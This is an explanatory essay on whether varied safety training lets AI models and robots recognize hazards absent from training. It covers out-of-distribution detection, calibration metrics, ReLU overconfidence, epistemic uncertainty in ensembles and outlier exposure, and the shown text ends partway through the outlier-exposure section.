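# Does diverse safety training teach AI models to recognize new dangers?

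## What would count as recognizing a new danger?

Safety training teaches an AI system how to behave around danger. Developers show a chatbot harmful requests paired with refusals, or show a household robot scenes in which it should stop. They may also train a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. A hazard is any situation, request or action that leads to harm if the system proceeds as usual. The training data for each of these systems contains a limited number of hazards. A novel danger is a hazard of a kind that the relevant safety training did not include.

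Developers often respond to the gap by training on more kinds of hazard, more phrasings and more environments. The idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, listed training on many data distributions as one way to get a model that works on a new one. It mentioned that one of its authors had seen this happen in speech recognition, but said that such a model would probably still need a way to detect inputs too novel for it to predict well. The agenda considered a model's behaviour on new data reasonable if the model often performs well and "knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Diverse training might produce one of these abilities without the other, and evidence that a model performs well on new data is easy to mistake for evidence that it can tell when it is performing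 badly.

### Three outcomes

Suppose a kitchen robot's safety training covered knives, hot pans and spills but not pressure, and someone tells it to heat soup in a sealed jar. The robot may decline because the scene looks enough like the hot-pan examples to trigger the same response. It may detect that the scene is unlike its training and stop or ask. Or it may go ahead, with an internal estimate of risk close to zero.

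Only the robot that stops because the scene is unfamiliar has recognized novelty. A robot that declines because the task resembles a known danger protects the person in the kitchen just as well this time. But it might also decline to warm an open bowl of soup, and it has no reason to decline the next new hazard if that one doesn't involve heat. Stopping to ask also requires someone to be there to answer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want a self-driving car to warn its driver and hand over control in scenes it has never met. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out that asking may not be an option in time-critical situations, which leaves some conservative default action.

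*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "known unknowns", which are mistakes a model makes with low confidence, from "unknown unknowns", which it makes with high confidence. In the paper's example, a classifier is trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Such mistakes are especially worrying for safety engineers because, unlike low-confidence ones, they give no signal that a human should review them.

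A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input, or wrong about one very like its training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs. At a brightness factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures as unfamiliar would have discarded mostly correct answers. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to an aviation system that finds the runway in camera images. They want one monitor for declared operating conditions such as weather, another for images unlike the training data, and a third for images the model is likely to get wrong.

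A benchmark that records only whether a system declined cannot show whether it recognized a new danger or responded to a resemblance to its training examples. Holding some examples out of training helps less than it seems to, because they can still resemble the training examples. *EMBGuard* (2026), a project on guardrails for robots, found that 52.9% of the actions in its held-out test set exactly matched a training action, and 95.65% matched under a looser measure of text similarity. In a second test set, which the researchers wrote by hand, 30.38% of the actions still matched exactly. But when they compared descriptions of the action and the hazard together, only about one test case in ten closely resembled a training case. Although the hazards were mostly new, most of the actions were familiar, so a guardrail could score well on such a test partly by remembering which actions tend to be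 dangerous.

### Ways of being new

Researchers call data in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. They usually divide the differences into covariate shift and semantic shift. In covariate shift, as Yang and colleagues define it, the distribution of inputs changes while the set of possible answers stays the same. In semantic shift, the answers change too, because new classes appear. A blurry photograph of a dog is a covariate shift, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark for OOD detection, that a good classifier should still label it a dog. An airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is a semantic shift, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the model cannot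 label it correctly. The ideal system keeps classifying inputs under covariate shift and flags inputs that belong to new classes.

Danger fits this scheme imperfectly. A familiar scam request in an unfamiliar language is a fair example of covariate shift, and the sealed jar is semantically new because pressure is a kind of hazard the robot never encountered. But a safety classifier normally has only two labels, safe and unsafe, and one of them is correct for the jar, whereas neither of the cat-and-dog classifier's labels is correct for the airplane. A safety classifier can therefore label a new hazard correctly by luck or because the hazard resembles a familiar one, so correct answers are limited evidence that it recognizes new dangers.

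Benchmarks also sort OOD data into near and far. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects as near and pictures of digits or textures as far. They could not divide datasets by meaning for the larger ImageNet collection, which has a thousand classes, so they divided them by how hard each dataset was to detect, and "near" there means little more than "hard to detect". The nearer a hazard is to those in training, the harder it should be to notice as new, but the more likely it is to trigger a trained response anyway.

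None of these boundaries is sharp. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously inside the distribution. "Familiar region" is still a useful loose term for the range of inputs where similar training examples support the model's good behaviour.

### Measuring alarms and confidence

Let a monitor give each case $x$ a score $S(x)$, higher for greater danger, and sound an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of real dangers it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little until someone fixes the false-positive rate. The usual way is to pick a tolerable rate $\alpha$, find the threshold $t_\alpha$ at which a fraction $\alpha$ of safe cases would set off the alarm, and then measure

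$$R_\alpha = P_{\text{unsafe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big).$$

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, use $\alpha = 0.01$ for MOOD, their test of monitors on failures absent from training. They set the threshold using familiar safe conversations, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for unfamiliar harmless ones. False alarms on those need to be counted separately.

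AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that AUROC is not ideal when one group is far larger than the other, and safe cases usually far outnumber dangerous ones. "Positive" means dangerous in some experiments and unfamiliar in others, so their results are not interchangeable. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is how likely the input is under the new source divided by how likely it is under the old one. This score does not depend on the model's mistakes. They want epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could remove, to estimate the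 avoidable error on each input. When they tested fourteen methods on both detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating avoidable error, the two rankings were largely different.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains it in steps: sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the predictions in it:

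$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

In Pavlovic's toy example with nine animal pictures, the top bin holds three predictions. Their average confidence is about 0.87 and two of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2, which gets a weight of three ninths. Adding the weighted gaps from the other bins gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.104. The result depends on the choice of bins. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also describes maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, still presents ECE as the figure that papers usually report.

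### A hundred unfamiliar scenes

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose four robots rate the same 100 scenes from outside their training, 20 of them dangerous, and each robot stops whenever it states a risk of 10% or more. The first gives every scene a risk of 100%, and the second gives every scene 0%. The third gives 60% to 30 scenes, 18 of them dangerous; 10% to 20 scenes, 2 of them dangerous; and 0% to the other 50, all harmless. The fourth has learned the overall rate of danger and gives every scene 20%.

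| Robot | Dangers caught (of 20) | Harmless scenes flagged (of 80) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stated risk matches outcomes | 20 | 30 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Says 20% every time | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0 |

The robot that flags everything and the robot whose stated risk matches the outcomes both have 100% recall. They differ once false alarms are limited. If a robot may stop for at most 15% of the harmless scenes, the second robot can raise its threshold to 60% and still catch 18 dangers, with 12 false alarms. The robot that flags everything can only stop for all the scenes or for none, so its recall within the limit is zero.

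ECE alone would also mislead. The robot that misses every danger scores better than the one that catches them all, because ECE treats a needless stop and a missed hazard as the same kind of error. The robot that says 20% every time gets a perfect score. Pavlovic makes the same point with a classifier that always answers "cat" at 70% confidence on data that is 70% cats. Calibration is useful, but without some ability to rank scenes, it shows only that a robot's estimates match the base rate.

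Averaging can also hide missed dangers. Suppose the robot that flags nothing also meets 9,900 familiar, harmless scenes and correctly assigns them zero risk. Its ECE over all 10,000 scenes is 0.002, which looks excellent despite the 20 missed dangers. Maximum calibration error is also 0.002, because every prediction falls in the same bin. A calibration figure is therefore informative about novel danger only if it is computed separately on the unfamiliar cases.

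### What "diversity" can mean

Training diversity means the number of distinct kinds of example in the data, not the total number of examples. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse, and found no agreement on what diversity meant. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diversity, and some curators treated size as a substitute. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) also reports that papers often leave the definition unclear.

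In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of harmful requests in safety data along three dimensions: vocabulary, the kind of harm the user intends, and the trick used to get past a refusal. They found that even in collections with varied wording, most requests could fall under a few kinds of harm, such as violent crime.

Answering this question requires distinguishing five kinds of variety in safety training. First, a developer can add new kinds of hazard, so that the kitchen robot also learns about electricity and fumes. Second, the developer can vary the surface form of one hazard, for example by showing the hot pan in other colours and lighting. Third, the developer can add environments, such as workshops and hospitals. Fourth, the developer can add harmless look-alikes, such as the jar with its lid off or a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.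 These teach the model the limits of what is dangerous, which helps prevent over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests. Fifth, the developer can add unfamiliar inputs from outside the task and train the model to be unsure about them, a method called outlier exposure in image classification.

Of the five, only outlier exposure directly rewards a model for being unsure. The other four normally reward the right answer, and a model can learn many right answers without learning the limits of its knowledge. Outlier exposure also has a testing problem. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier version of their benchmark let the categories of the training outliers overlap with those of the test outliers, so the test became ordinary classification of categories the model had already seen.

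### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis, which we can call the recognition hypothesis, is that with enough variety in its training, a model goes beyond memorizing cases and learns something general. It might learn what makes situations harmful, or where its own experience ends. It then catches dangers that weren't in its training, or at least becomes less confident when it meets them. Under the competing coverage hypothesis, each added type of example only widens the range of situations familiar to the model, and the model is as confident just outside the new range as it was just outside the old one.

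Both hypotheses allow that diverse training improves average scores. They differ on hazards that developers have deliberately held out.

| On held-out hazards | Recognition hypothesis | Coverage hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | Rises with variety, even for hazards unlike any in training | Rises mainly for hazards close to an added one |
| Confidence on the misses | Falls, so that missed dangers carry a middling stated risk | Stays about as high as on familiar safe cases |
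| False alarms | Some pauses on unfamiliar harmless cases; look-alikes of known hazards mostly pass | Gather on harmless cases that resemble known hazards; other unfamiliar cases pass without notice |
| Change with distance from training | Confidence declines as inputs get stranger | Recall drops beyond the familiar region and confidence does not follow |

A rise in recall is the weakest of these signs, since both hypotheses predict it for near hazards and a model that flags more inputs of every kind will show it too. The model's confidence on the dangers it misses is probably the most telling sign, though experimenters have to record it separately. It also distinguishes the two versions of the recognition hypothesis, because a model might learn a broad concept of harm, catch many new dangers with it, and still be fully confident that the ones it misses are safe.

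An input's distance from the training data is awkward to measure. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty reflects that distance, whereas an ordinary network's confidence depends on distance from its decision boundary. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) tests for distance awareness by sampling directions that lead away from the nearest training point and measuring the fraction along which uncertainty rises. This works when inputs are points in a space with an agreed measure of distance. For requests and kitchen scenes, the measure has to be chosen, and the overlap figures from *EMBGuard* show how much the results can depend on that choice.

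Confidence may also fall with distance from the training data for reasons unrelated to diversity. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess a model could make without looking at the input. For a guard model whose training conversations were half unsafe, that guess would be a 50% risk, and the drift would look very much like recognition of danger. For a robot trained on scenes of which 2% were dangerous, the guess would be 2%, so the robot would rate the strangest scenes as safe. A fair test of diversity therefore compares a narrowly and a broadly trained model at the same distance, with the same share of dangerous examples in training.

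## Why can a model be confident about inputs unlike its training data?

Suppose a robot judges whether a surface is dangerous to touch from its temperature alone. Like many classifiers, it computes a score called a logit, $z$, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It was trained on surfaces from −10 °C to 110 °C and learned a logit that is zero at 50 °C and rises by one for every 20 degrees. At 70 °C the logit is 1, so the estimated probability of danger is 73%. At 110 °C, the highest temperature in training, the logit is 3 and the probability is 95%. At 250 °C, far outside the training range, the logit is 10 and the probability is 99.995%.

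So the robot is most confident where it has no data. This does no harm with a hot oven, because hotter surfaces are more dangerous. But a metal plate at −150 °C gets a logit of −10, so the robot calls it safe with the same 99.995% confidence, although the plate would injure anyone who touched it. Nothing in the training data shows which of these two extrapolations is wrong.

### Confidence far from the data

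The general result comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. This divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take some input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight path cannot re-enter one it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the path eventually stays in one of them for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, with a fixed slope $v_k$ and offset $a_k$. The class $k^*$ whose logit rises fastest pulls away from the rest, and its probability is

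$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1,$$

because every exponent goes to minus infinity. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in that region. Temperature scaling, a common repair for calibration that divides all the logits by one constant, only postpones the effect.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 typically reached 99.9% confidence once they had multiplied the noise by about eight. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of them.

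The effect was milder on natural images. The same network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test pictures, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 76.4% on pictures of objects from other classes. The drift towards a constant guess that Kang and colleagues describe is visible here, but confidence stayed far above the 10% that a model with no information would give each of the ten classes. Confidence also had no obvious relation to how far the inputs were from the training data, since plain noise got 82.5%, more than the house numbers or the unfamiliar objects. A network trained on handwritten digits did better on noise, with an average confidence of 46.3%.

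Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to inputs near one training point, and its response fades with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. They considered getting a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem.

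### Which class, or any class?

Li and colleagues raise an objection that would hold even if confidence did fall with distance from the training data. A classifier's probabilities cover only the classes it was trained on, and they add up to one. A high probability for "truck" therefore means that "truck" fits better than the other classes, even if none of them fits. They trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

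Checking a network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a class, instead of its labels may not reveal an unfamiliar input, because training rewards only features that help separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it reached 95% accuracy, and its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. They then scored each picture by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class's cluster, adjusted for the spread of the features. This score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

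The argument also applies to safety training, even though one of a safety classifier's two labels is always correct, because the classifier may lack the features to tell which one. If no training example depended on pressure, training did not reward the kitchen robot for representing whether a lid was sealed, so it may represent the sealed jar like any other jar. Such overlap does the most damage when the new hazard's closest match in the classifier's features is something harmless rather than a known danger.

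These toy cases might exaggerate the problem, so Li and colleagues also tested fourteen models on ImageNet against three sets of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images would pass, then counted how many unfamiliar ones did. Random guessing would let through 95% of them. When the score was the highest class probability, an average of 66.5% passed, and the averages for three other scores computed from the logits were also over 60%. Confidence is therefore somewhat informative about whether an image is unfamiliar, but most unfamiliar images still pass at this setting. All of these scores did about as well as chance on one category, striped textures.

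Models are also often unsure about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and models are unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these ambiguous pictures with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC fell to around 0.6. A detector based on uncertainty would flag both. Similarly, a guard model might be less sure about a borderline request of a well-known type than about a new kind of attack.

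To estimate how much of this a better detector could fix, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method using those features, though a more flexible classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. Real detectors fell well short of even this benchmark, largely because they weighed all features alike. Keeping only the features that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of outliers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one set of outliers made detection worse on the others. If "unfamiliar" were a single property that a network could learn to represent, features chosen for one set would probably work better on the others.

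Some reported failures have simpler causes, such as errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark had mistakenly included one of the training classes among its outliers. Correcting the mistake raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Real detectors still performed worse than ones with access to the outliers, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result.

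Their evidence from language is weaker than it looks. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs derived from image captions. At the same threshold, at least 95% of the pairs passed as familiar under every score, which is no better than chance. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so there was no new class to detect. If the model classified the pairs correctly, its confidence was justified.

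### When all the models agree

A more principled approach is to ask how far several plausible models disagree. One network's confidence cannot show whether the data forced its answer or merely permitted it. With a range of parameters $\Theta$ that all fit the training data, total uncertainty about a label $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big] + I(Y;\Theta).$$

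Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second, the mutual information, measures disagreement between them and is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If two models both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat, the total uncertainty is one bit and the disagreement is zero. If one is 99% sure of a cat and the other 99% sure of a dog, the total is still one bit, but about 0.92 of it is disagreement.

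Researchers hope that models will agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on others. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reported this pattern in epistemic uncertainty, which fell as the training set grew but rose considerably on test images far from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still recommends model uncertainty as the "premier method" for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and researchers also use it in reinforcement learning.

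It also limits the runaway confidence of ReLU networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single best set of weights with a bell-shaped distribution over weights. For the surface-touching robot, let $x$ be the distance from the boundary in units of 20 degrees, $m$ the average slope and $s$ the spread of plausible slopes. Their approximation then gives the logit

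$$z(x) = \frac{m\,x}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}s^2x^2}}.$$

Far from the boundary, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so the logit levels off at $m/(s\sqrt{\pi/8})$. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a similar cap holds for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer's weights get a distribution. More data shrinks $s$, which raises the cap. The table below shows this for a slope of 1, with a spread of 1 when data is scarce and 0.1 with a hundred times as much data from the same range of temperatures.

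| Surface temperature | Risk stated by a single classifier | Risk with little data | Risk with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 °C | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 250 °C | 99.995% | 83% | 99.98% |
| −150 °C | 0.005% | 17% | 0.02% |

With little data, about one in six plausible slopes is negative. A classifier with a negative slope would label the frozen plate dangerous, so the plausible classifiers disagree sharply about it. With a hundred times the data, almost no negative slopes remain, so the classifiers agree that the plate is safe, even though none of the new data came from near −150 °C.

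Li and colleagues' main argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs is that, with unlimited familiar data, the range of plausible parameters shrinks to a point, leaving no disagreement about any input. If disagreement were the right test, its disappearance would imply that no unfamiliar inputs exist. In their experiment, they took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, with a distribution over that layer's weights. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, and the model came to behave like an ordinary one with a single set of weights.

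Whether more ordinary training data makes a model worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs depends on which candidate models count as plausible. The surface-touching robot's candidates are all straight lines, and no straight line predicts danger at both extremes of temperature. If curves were also allowed, some would fit all the data between −10 °C and 110 °C and still predict that the frozen plate is dangerous. More data from that range would never rule those curves out.

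*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) develops this objection. If familiar data cannot settle which of several explanations is right, true epistemic uncertainty can stay constant or even rise as such data accumulates. In one experiment, the researchers built a problem whose true epistemic uncertainty was fixed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the estimate from an ensemble of eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 over training. They also examined ensembles of linear models with more parameters than data points. In directions the training data did not cover, the models' disagreement depended only on the spread the researchers had chosen for the starting weights, so it matched the true uncertainty only when that spread happened to be the right size.

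*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between "visible" and "invisible" epistemic uncertainty. Most methods vary the weights within one fixed architecture, and the paper argues that earlier scaling results describe only the visible part. The two parts shrink at different rates, and ensembles capture a growing share of the total as scale increases. This is mildly encouraging for large models, though a larger share of a shrinking total may still be a weak signal.

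Experiments disagree about the effect of more training data. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports that, contrary to Li and colleagues' result, more data widened the gap in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied both model size and the amount of data, using ensembles of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Large models with plenty of data detected the house numbers well, but detection fell below chance for small models with plenty of data and for large models with little. Li and colleagues fitted only one layer, on fixed features, to three classes, which is closer to a small model with plenty of data. That may explain why more data hurt in their experiment. Their result doesn't show that more data would hurt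 a large network that can also learn new features.

Fellaji and Pennerath found that bigger models disagreed less with one another on handwritten digits, although they had expected more disagreement because bigger models can fit the same data in more ways. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes this collapse in disagreement as commonly observed. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) hypothesizes that a wide network already averages over many parts that act like separate models, so separately trained wide networks arrive at nearly the same average, as two large opinion polls do.

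The same experiments show why a detection score can stay high even as models become less uncertain. As Kirsch widened networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement shrank on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Yet AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly, because the clothing still ranked above the digits in disagreement. A developer who recalibrates the alarm threshold for each model would see no problem, but a robot that stops only when disagreement reaches a fixed level would stop less often as its networks grew.

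### Does broader pretraining help?

The extra data discussed so far came from the same source as the original data, but pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can expose a model to far more varied material than its eventual task needs. Li and colleagues agree that this usually helps. More varied images lead a network to learn more features, some of which will happen to separate familiar inputs from new ones. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained only on ImageNet classified 77.4% of the hardest unfamiliar images as familiar. The figure was 56.2% for the largest model in the study, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on internet-scale data.

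Even so, progress was slow. On the same test, the researchers estimated that the best possible detector using the largest model's features would still have an error rate above 5%, and actual detectors did much worse. The two models differ in size and training method as well as data, so the comparison does not show that more varied data alone caused the improvement.

A larger comparison of 54 models gives a better idea of where the gains come from. Among models with low or middling accuracy on ImageNet, detection of unfamiliar images generally improved with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the two were less closely related, and the pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more categories, were much better at detection, though their accuracy was about the same. But the unfamiliar test images also came from ImageNet-21K, so these models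 had very likely seen the test categories, and perhaps the test images themselves, during pretraining.

Li and colleagues call this an edge case and say that such exposure softens the underlying problem. Of the two hypotheses, it supports coverage, because the improvement was greatest when the pretraining data already contained the "new" categories, and the remaining error shrank slowly elsewhere. The improvement could still be useful, since a novel danger is one that the *safety* training left out, and a large language model's pretraining text almost certainly describes exploding jars, toxic fumes and most other hazards that people have written about. A model might use that background to notice a danger its safety training never covered. The results from image classifiers show that earlier exposure can make such detection possible, but not that safety training will teach a model to use its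 background knowledge this way.

### Accuracy and detection come apart

Developers can also add variety without collecting new data, by cropping, distorting or blending the pictures they have. This usually raises accuracy, and researchers have often assumed that more accurate models are also better at detecting unfamiliar images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested that assumption on 56 networks that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and dataset (ImageNet) and differed only in their training recipe. They tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight sets of unfamiliar images that ranged from objects similar to the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic test patterns.

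Average detection rose with accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38, and then fell slightly, with a correlation of −0.082. Over all the models, the correlation was 0.04. The decline is very weak, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, and is statistically significant only because the study has so many combinations of model, detector and test set. The rise also needs careful interpretation, because most of the less accurate models had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input and lowers its accuracy. These models therefore differed from the others in more than the diversity of their training.

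Beyond the standard training recipe, gains in accuracy don't seem to reliably improve detection. Some recipes made some detectors perform worse. Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such aggressive methods compressed the networks' features and narrowed the range of their highest logits, so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. Performance fell most for detectors tuned to the behaviour of a standard network. The pairing of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. A detector that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next, even if the new version is better at its task.

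The study also measured novelty detection separately from mistake detection. The highest class probability was good at identifying a network's errors on familiar images, with an AUROC of 84.75%. It was also good at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had classified correctly (90.72%), but much worse when the network had misclassified the familiar images (67.70%). GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored about 89.7% on novelty in both cases, but only 50.03%, or chance level, on mistakes. A robot that relied on GRAM would therefore often notice an unfamiliar kitchen but have no warning of its own errors in a familiar one.

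### Errors towards too little confidence

Variety in training can also make a model less confident than it should be. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that adding Mixup, a form of data augmentation, to an ensemble raised accuracy but worsened calibration on ordinary test images. The networks were right more often than their confidence implied. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, expected calibration error rose from 2.96% to 4.19%. The usual expectation had been that combining data augmentation with ensembles would improve calibration further, since each tended to improve it alone.

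The cause was the labels rather than the variety of the pictures. When Mixup blends a cat with a dog, it also trains the network to answer, for example, 60% cat and 40% dog. This lowers the network's confidence, and averaging over an ensemble lowers it further, so together they lower it too much. Label smoothing, which softens the labels but leaves the pictures alone, did similar harm, while AugMix, which distorts pictures in many ways but keeps their labels, did not.

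The lower confidence did no such harm on pictures with added noise, blur or other corruption, because the networks tended to be overconfident on them. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, adding Mixup cut calibration error on corrupted pictures from 7.1% to 4.8%. Some of that improvement comes from lowering confidence on every answer, which helps on hard cases but not on easy ones. But a toy experiment with five clusters of points suggests that soft labels may have a small further effect. An ordinary ensemble was extremely confident nearly everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, whereas the ensemble trained with Mixup was confident only close to the clusters.

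Training on more varied inputs without changing their labels can also improve calibration under covariate shift, but perhaps for a different reason. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 with a version of AugMix that excluded the corruptions used in the test. This reduced error on corrupted pictures from 27.0% to 11.6%, and calibration error from 13.2% to 4.3%. Varying the strength of the distortions between ensemble members brought a further, mostly small, improvement. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence must have risen from about 86% to 93%. The networks would then have become better calibrated because their accuracy rose more than their confidence. Higher accuracy can justify more confidence on pictures of classes the networks know, but not on pictures of new classes, which Stickland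 and Murray did not test.

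## Does training on varied examples of the unfamiliar teach a model to spot the rest?

Outlier exposure trains a model on examples that belong to none of the classes it knows, whereas cropping, distorting or blending pictures adds variety within those classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and claimed that detectors trained on large, varied collections of outliers generalize to kinds of outlier they have never seen. The recognition hypothesis should be most likely to hold for outlier exposure, because it is the only form of training variety that directly rewards a model for being unsure.

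### How outlier exposure works

A developer starts with a classifier for $K$ classes and two collections of data: labelled examples of those classes, $D_{\text{in}}$, and outliers, $D_{\text{out}}$. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which falls as the model puts more probability on the correct label $y$. The second term is lowest when the model's probabilities for an outlier match the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

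Suppose a classifier with ten classes is 99% sure that an outlier is a truck and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine classes. The loss on that outlier is about 6.1. If the classifier gave every class 10%, the loss would be 2.3, the lowest possible value. After training, the developer reads the highest class probability as before and flags the input if that probability is below a threshold.

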